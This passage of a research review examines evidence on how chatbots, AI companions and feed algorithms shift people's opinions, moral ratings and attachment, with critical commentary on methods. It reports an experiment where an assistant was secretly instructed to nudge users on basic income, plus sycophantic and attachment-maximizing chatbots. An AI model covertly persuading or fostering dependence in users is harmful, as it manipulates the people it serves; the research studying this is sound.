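These models also relied on facts and evidence more than on psychological tricks, and those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. David Rand, a senior author of this study and the British one, told AIhub that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission" (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). Checking every claim would therefore not be enough to protect the range of views people consider.

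Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That probably made them more careful than people who ask an assistant an ordinary question about an election.

Changing an answer on a survey takes no effort, so researchers have also measured what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to discuss one of eight real petitions with a chatbot, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in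 the second.

The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

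These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they do not show that a person's own attitudes and actions are unrelated. Each also rests on only fifteen or eight data points, which is few for estimating a correlation, especially since all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. In the study, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did, which plausibly explains the mismatch.

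Political action can change without anyone's values changing, so a rise in petition signing is poor evidence that values have worsened. But a study that measures only attitudes would miss the effect of a chatbot that makes one side much more active without changing anyone's opinions. That increase in activity could affect who ends up governing AI.

### Moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change what people judge to be right and wrong, using 53 participants recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They rated how immoral each act was on a scale from 1 to 9, and how much punishment the person deserved.

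Participants rated each of eight scenarios, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios a third time.

The chatbot argued for a lower rating when someone's rating was above 5 and for a higher one when it was below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though those averages come from only 26 people. Average ratings of the control scenarios barely changed.

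The difficulty is that high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise even when nobody tries to persuade anyone. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People's ratings vary somewhat from one occasion to the next, so an unusually high first rating is partly chance, and the second is likely to be closer to the average. If the average and spread of the ratings stay the same, and r is the correlation between first and second ratings, then:

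expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

With an average rating of 5.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, people who first gave a 7.5 would give 7.1 on average the second time, and people who first gave a 3 would give 3.5. The chatbot was pushing in the same directions. The steady control average doesn't rule this problem out, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up cancel out in the average.

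Teng and colleagues reply to this in their supplementary material. They split the control scenarios into those participants first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compare each group with the scenarios where the chatbot tried to move ratings in the matching direction. Immediately after the conversation, ratings in neither control group had changed significantly, and the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved further. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and borderline for leniency (p = 0.045). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conversations had no effect.

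So regression to the mean probably does not explain the immediate change. But the control conversations were about topics such as pets, so participants spent five minutes thinking only about the scenarios on which the chatbot tried to persuade them. That much thought may make people's views more moderate whatever the chatbot argues, which would also lower high ratings and raise low ones. A chatbot that discussed the same scenarios neutrally would have been a better control. It would have been better still to choose the direction of persuasion at random for every scenario. The chatbot did this only when the first rating was exactly 5.

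The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, ratings of the high-rated control scenarios fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted. It could equally mean that the effect was wearing off, because the fall in the control ratings narrowed the gap that the conversation had opened. Measuring how much of the effect was left would require comparing the whole change from the first rating to the follow-up in both groups, which Teng and colleagues do not report for the divided controls. There is also no good evidence for their suggestion that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, since the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change significantly.

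The chatbot's effect on punishment ratings was small and inconsistent. Overall, the ratings shifted slightly right after the conversation, but two weeks later they did not differ significantly from those for the control scenarios. If participants had really come to see nepotism as less wrong, one might expect them to want milder punishment for it. The researchers answer that the chatbot targeted only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment.

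Even a lasting change in these ratings might not reflect a change in values. To make people more lenient, the chatbot raised considerations such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. A participant might then picture the manager's situation differently while still judging it by the same principles. The study does not establish that a short conversation durably changes what people value.

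### Biased writing assistants and warnings

AI can also influence people who never discuss the issue with it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph favouring that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

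Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Biased suggestions again drew people's stated attitudes towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, which are closer to moral questions than housing policy is, although facts about deterrence or reoffending could still change opinions on them. Few people realised that the assistant was influencing them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced its effect.

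Warnings seem to work better against a chatbot that argues openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. This warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. The warning did not significantly lower trust in AI in general.

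In this study too, the chatbot argued against most participants' starting positions, so regression to the mean inflates the raw changes, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge. This does not undermine the comparison between people with and without a warning, because it affects both groups in the same way. The warning may even have removed more than half of the real persuasion, since part of the control group's change was not persuasion. The absolute effect was modest, at about two points on a 100-point scale.

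The two kinds of warning had different wording, so the studies do not show exactly why one worked and the other failed. One possible reason is that people can argue with a chatbot that makes a case to them, whereas a suggested phrase they accept becomes part of their own text, leaving no obvious opponent to resist.

These results bear on whether a delay would prepare people for stronger AI. Orchinik and Rand's warning took under a minute to read, which suggests that people could learn some resistance with little effort. But they measured its effect straight after one conversation, and people may stop noticing a warning that they see every day. They also did not test whether the warning makes people resist accurate arguments, such as those that chatbots have used to correct conspiracy beliefs. If people mostly learned to be wary of open argument during a delay, they might still be unprepared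 for an assistant that influences them as they write.

### From one paid conversation to years of use

Randomised experiments like these can show that a conversation caused a change, and for political opinions this finding has held across several countries and many models. They don't measure how often people would have such conversations in ordinary life. Participants were paid to keep talking, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may be hard to engage this way outside a survey. The median participant in Chen and colleagues' experiments typed only 68 words in total. Field experiments, one of which lasted eight weeks, come closer to normal use.

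The chatbots were also instructed to persuade. Most assistants aren't, so their influence depends on how often they favour one side without being asked. But someone who relies on an assistant every day may trust it more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey.

The hardest thing to infer is how repeated effects add up. Suppose a conversation moves a person's opinion by 9 points and 40% of that is left after a month, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Now suppose the person has a similar conversation every month, always pushing the same way and always working equally well. If what remains keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total can never exceed

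9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15 points.

If the remaining 40% is permanent, each conversation adds 3.6 points, and after a year the person has moved by more than 40 points. A single follow-up after one month is consistent with both cases. Neither case is a forecast, since people would probably get used to the arguments and respond less each time, but they show how little we can infer about a ten-year delay from a one-month result.

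If rival campaigns all use persuasive chatbots, many of their effects could cancel out, as the effects of rival advertising partly do. But a bias shared by the few assistants that almost everyone uses would not cancel out, so even if it were much weaker than the persuasion in these experiments, it could still shift the opinions of a whole society, including the people building AI, over a long delay.

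## Field experiments with chatbots and AI companions

Survey experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but on their own, people mostly talk to chatbots about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a working assistant for three months and secretly told it to try to persuade some of them. This is the most direct test so far of whether the large effects found in survey experiments carry over to everyday use, and they mostly did not for covert persuasion on a single policy.

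### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file upload, on top of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI could bring a summary of their preferences, so that the new assistant would feel familiar sooner. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Trust in the assistant rose slightly over that month.

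They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had an assistant with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The assistant argued against the policy to people who had supported it and for the policy to people who had opposed it. The instructions were to "gently guide the conversation" with one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic came up naturally, as in a discussion of jobs, taxes or automation.

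Everyone else kept the unmodified assistant for those eight weeks. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, as in a typical survey experiment. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead. About 81% of each group took the survey. This design measures both kinds of persuasion on the same issue in the same population.

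Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD on an index of three questions about basic income, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. If answers are normally distributed, someone at the median would move to the 51st percentile after covert persuasion and to the 64th after the open conversation. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the covert assistant shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

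The uncertainty range for the covert effect runs from about zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

### Why the effect was so small

The assistant rarely had a chance to argue its position on basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the subject never came up for 40% of the people with the covert assistant. It came up in about 3.4% of their conversations, although the researchers had chosen basic income partly because it is easier to work into everyday conversation than abortion or immigration.

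Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being assigned the covert assistant raised the share of people who received its argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on those who never received the argument, the effect on those who did was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The difference in length probably explains much of the gap. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. If every word counted equally, 54 words would move opinions by about 0.09 SD, which is close to 0.07. This rough calculation ignores repeated mentions, which should have raised the total, and forgetting, which should have lowered it.

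There are hints that the effect faded quickly. The covert effect was about 0.10 SD among participants whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those whose conversations had done so in the seven days before it. Participants' own choice of topics determined which group they fell into, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

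Velez and colleagues also examined whether more exposure brought more change. They used each person's conversations from the first month to predict how many openings for persuasion the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. Opinions changed by about the same amount in both groups.

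This test could have missed a cumulative effect. If the overall effect of 0.034 SD had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, each one would have added roughly 0.03 SD, and the most exposed third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the least exposed, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The result therefore doesn't show how hearing the argument two hundred times, rather than twice, would affect someone.

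The assistant could persuade people when the subject did come up. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it, and randomly gave some of them a version that presented social media favourably. Those people became 0.17 SD more favourable towards social media than people who had a balanced discussion, and 0.10 SD of the difference remained three weeks later. A familiar assistant with a hidden slant can therefore change opinions if something prompts people to discuss the subject with it.

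### Detection, and the limits of the experiment

Even with such restrained instructions, users of the covert assistant rated it as more biased than the ordinary assistant's users rated theirs, by 0.12 SD, and as trying harder to persuade them, by 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. The two groups trusted their assistants equally and sent about the same number of messages, but participants earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, which may have kept people from leaving.

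Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to be both persuasive and unnoticed, because pushing harder would drive users away. That protection depends on users having another assistant to switch to, so it would be weaker if all the popular assistants leaned the same way.

The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and the payments and suggested topics created extra opportunities to persuade. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

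Other features, by contrast, may have reduced the effect. The assistant could raise the subject only briefly, and nobody had trained it to persuade, although post-training was among the most effective methods in the British survey experiments. Participants had used it for only four weeks, and the consent form warned them that they might meet persuasive material. A company could change all of this over a decade. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the end but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody measured how long either kind of persuasion lasted.

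### From one policy to a model's general outlook

The argument against a delay is mainly about values, and an assistant could influence those without promoting any policy. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) distinguish a belief shift, a change in one belief, from epistemic drift, a lasting change in how a person forms beliefs. They think drift may matter more, but their paper is conceptual and does not measure how common it is. The basic income experiment tested for a belief shift.

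An assistant could express a general outlook without a particular topic coming up. For example, it might tend to treat family quarrels as questions of personal boundaries and seldom as questions of duty. That tendency could affect its advice about an ageing parent, a wedding or a job in another city, so users would encounter it far more often than they encountered the topic of basic income.

The experiment could not have picked up such an influence. All three groups used the same two models, so any effect of the models' ordinary outlook would be missed when comparing them. Audits have a similar weakness. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect a covert campaign by watching for changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions, but this would miss an outlook that the model has had since its release.

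There are also reasons to think the small effect does carry over. Passing remarks had little effect even on people who read them, and advice usually expresses values less explicitly than a remark about basic income expresses a view. People also presumably hold their moral views more firmly than their views on a payment they have hardly considered. The experiment is good evidence that a company could not quietly swing opinion on a policy of its choice within weeks, but it is weak evidence either way about slow changes in values. A better test of those would randomly assign people assistants with different general outlooks for many months and then ask them about moral questions.

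### How many people use AI for company

A chatbot has more chances to influence someone who treats it as a friend than someone who uses it to plan holidays. AI companionship is already common, especially among young people, who are the most likely to be in charge at the end of a long delay. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Still, about 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship. In most of the countries, medium was the most common rating for the quality of AI companionship.

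Some adults also use AI for companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before a trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures depend on how such use is defined, and the 33% can include people who had only one such conversation during the year.

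Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship. Rules that covered only companion apps during a delay would therefore miss most of this use.

### Trials of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

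The table gives the differences between people with the warm versions and people with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of warm rather than cold AI, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
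| Believing that AI is really conscious | +4.9 |

Participants enjoyed the conversations less over time, and the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues see a resemblance to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants fitted that pattern, with roughly one additional case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

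Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, and people found the warmest version off-putting. The researchers compared their versions with 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that commercial models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral version to the one that produced the most attachment. Without outside intervention, companies may settle near the level of warmth that people find hardest to give up, because they tend to train models on ratings of single conversations, and warmth is most appealing at first.

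In one trial, using a warm chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). Both estimates were within 0.04 SD of zero. Together with other trials, this suggests that a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over the longer term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each chatbot session, though the relief tended to shrink from day to day. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial in which the comparison group played word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial's 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming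 than the companion.

### Separating the chatbot's effect from the user's habits

The randomised part of a four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI falls well short of proving that chatbots cause loneliness, although people often cite the trial as proof. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

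At equal amounts of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics made people very slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic did. Because these comparisons hold usage time constant, and the voices led people to talk for longer, they do not measure the full effect of giving someone a talking chatbot.

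People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on the AI, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship was falling apart that month might well have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier anyway. Across all the groups, loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain these declines, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

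The two large trials had conflicting results on emotional conversations. In the British trial, emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points compared with political conversations, and left their emotional health 0.06 SD worse. In the American trial, personal topics lowered dependence. The comparison groups and the questions about dependence differed between the trials, which may fully explain the conflict. Neither result is a sound basis for a forecast.

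*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using it. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use it more for companionship and share more personal information. People with stronger social engagement with Character.AI at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

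Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI companions displace human company. Their study is the only evidence here that covers as much as a year, but it cannot establish that interpretation. They measured chatbot use, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so people who had lost touch with their friends may have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Gallup's researchers give the same caution about their finding that young people with AI friends are lonelier. Nearly two thirds of the original Character.AI users did not return for the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

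### Effects on views of AI and of other people

These trials mostly measured feelings and habits, and their few results on moral questions are indirect. The most relevant is an increase of 4.9 points in the belief that AI is really conscious. This factual belief has moral consequences, because someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer has a reason to object to deleting it. If a month of use can shift the belief, years of use could affect what people who build or regulate advanced AI think they owe to it. Whether this would be a change for the worse depends on whether the systems are conscious, which nobody knows. The shift should worry people either way, because it came from the chatbot's manner, which is no evidence about its inner life.

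In a parallel trial, people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Warmth had no detectable effect on their beliefs about consciousness. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated conversations. They may be right, but the effect of a single conversation had four weeks to fade, whereas people who had conversations for a month answered at the end of that month.

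Chatbots can also change what people expect from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed whatever users thought with a neutral one in a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. People with the affirming version became 0.2 SD less satisfied with their real social lives. They did not spend less time with others or become less intellectually humble. The latter is some evidence against the idea that a few weeks of flattery makes people less willing to admit they might be wrong.

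*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it matters how much information a chatbot has about its user. The team at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, one had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and one had neither. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close they felt, or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted from an AI in a later task. These results fit the British trial, where memory of past conversations also had little effect on attachment, and the survey experiments in which personal information barely improved persuasion.

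After the five days, participants found it more acceptable than before to seek friendship or care from a chatbot and to tell it intimate things. These are social norms, which are closer to values than an opinion on basic income is. But every participant used a chatbot, so there is no comparison group for the change over time. Some of it may come from answering the same questions twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

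In the same trial's randomised comparison, people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, or only remembered their conversations, became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a form feels less like a person, and so is harder to substitute for one. The difference was statistically clear for advice from experts and borderline for advice from friends. It was one result among many tests and needs to be replicated. If it holds, a small design choice could affect whether people keep consulting one another during a delay, and therefore the range of views they hear.

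None of these trials combined attachment with persuasion, so Beth Barnes's guess that a companion could become about as influential as a charismatic partner remains untested. To test it, researchers would have to give people a companion they grew fond of and have it favour a moral or political view for months. The nearest evidence comes from the basic income experiment. The covert effect there was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

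## Field experiments with social media feeds

People have lived with recommender systems for much longer than with ChatGPT, which is only four years old. A recommender system is AI software that chooses and orders what a person sees in a feed. Twitter, now called X, introduced one in 2016, some years after Facebook, and billions of people now use social media. Recommender systems are the closest precedent for spending years with pre-transformative AI, and people would keep using them during a delay.

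### How a feed ranks posts

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the usual steps for choosing which posts each user sees. Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, and each reads a few hundred at most. The system first removes plainly illegal material, then selects a shortlist of posts for each user, and finally ranks the shortlist and mixes in advertisements.

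Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want people to stay. "Keep this person entertained" is too vague a goal for ranking posts, so companies use engagement as a stand-in, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, replying and sharing. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In simplified form, such a system multiplies the probability p of each action by a weight w and adds up the results:

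score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

The weights strongly affect which posts appear first. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 27, and nothing else counts. A photograph of a friend's garden, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, scores 0.235. A political insult with a 2% chance of each scores 0.56, so it appears first even if the reply would be a complaint. The system then uses any such complaint as data for its next prediction.

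### Engagement and what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm chose and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts without knowing which list they came from.

The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. After reading its political posts, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side. Users said they very slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but they liked its political posts 0.18 SD less than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own tests had nonetheless shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm.

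Ranking by stated preference would have drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Such a feed might be more pleasant but narrow the range of views people consider. However, the researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and a platform with more posts might be able to find civil ones from the other side.

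Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts, as labeled by an AI model. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those accounts' posts correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

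The researchers suspect that replies explain much of this. People like and share posts that fit their values, but they often reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 961 actions by 149 people. The study also measured which values people saw, but seeing other people's values every day does not necessarily change one's own, and might even harden them.

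### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication of the results.

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less incivility. There was no significant change in their political knowledge, attitudes or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel about their own party than the other one).

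*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular idea that feeds trap people among those who agree with them. For three months, the researchers reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% for some of 23,377 Facebook users. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. One reason may be that politics made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw.

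These experiments are good tests of whether changing a feed for three months changes its users' politics, but poor tests of whether feeds have changed a society over many years. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 1.1 SD over four decades, or roughly 0.007 SD every three months. If feeds caused all of the recent rise, and changing them stopped it without reversing it, the experimental group would differ from everyone else by about 0.007 SD after three months. The smallest effect on polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019 SD.

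Feeds probably did not cause most of the rise in polarization. It began long before they existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. The evidence on factual beliefs is also fairly reassuring. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) describes political misinformation as a tiny part of social media, and cites a survey that followed Americans in 2016 and found no clear link between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs.

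Researchers dispute what the chronological feed experiment compared. Guess and colleagues reported that people with the algorithmic feed saw 41% less untrustworthy content than people with the chronological feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary safeguards.

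The criticism applies mainly to what people saw, but it also weakens the result on attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, and the ordinary algorithm might have had a larger effect. Even the effect on engagement may depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling paper, estimates that a chronological feed usually reduces engagement but would increase it in about a third of months.

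### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most Facebook users in 2020 had already spent years with its algorithm. If the algorithm affects people mainly when they first start using it, removing it later might change nothing. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning an algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

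The table shows the effects of each switch, in SD, compared with people who kept their original feed. For political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
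| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, and switching it off did not reverse the shift. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal, which would have made the combined figure about −0.12.

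Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and far fewer from news organisations, which supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. Some people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even in a chronological feed. The researchers found that such a feed would have shown these people about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than appeared in the feeds of people who had never switched.

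This suggests that the algorithm's effects last after it is switched off, but the study did not observe this directly, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and later off again. The two columns of the table describe different people, since those who already used the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default. They were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways that nobody measured. A better test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other, switch some of them after a few months, and follow them all for at least a year.

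If the explanation is right, the algorithm's influence lasts because it changed people's surroundings, and they still hear from the activists they chose to follow. This is more reversible than a lasting change in character because people can unfollow an account, but most won't if they no longer notice how they came to follow it. Over a long delay, people could make many such choices with AI's help, including what to read, whom to befriend and which career to enter, and the effects would continue after the AI was gone.

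Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this explanation, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that in a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization, although the measure of polarization combined feelings about the parties with the kinds of news people had seen. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* reports an experiment during the 2022 French election. Its results, combined with those of earlier studies, suggest that leaving improves well-being by about 0.05 SD, but that people who stay know more about the news.

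The X study is also relevant to the difference between opinions and values. The algorithm changed people's views on current issues but not which party they identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment lasts. That is possible, but the study would also have found no change after seven weeks if feeds never affected these identities.

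### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

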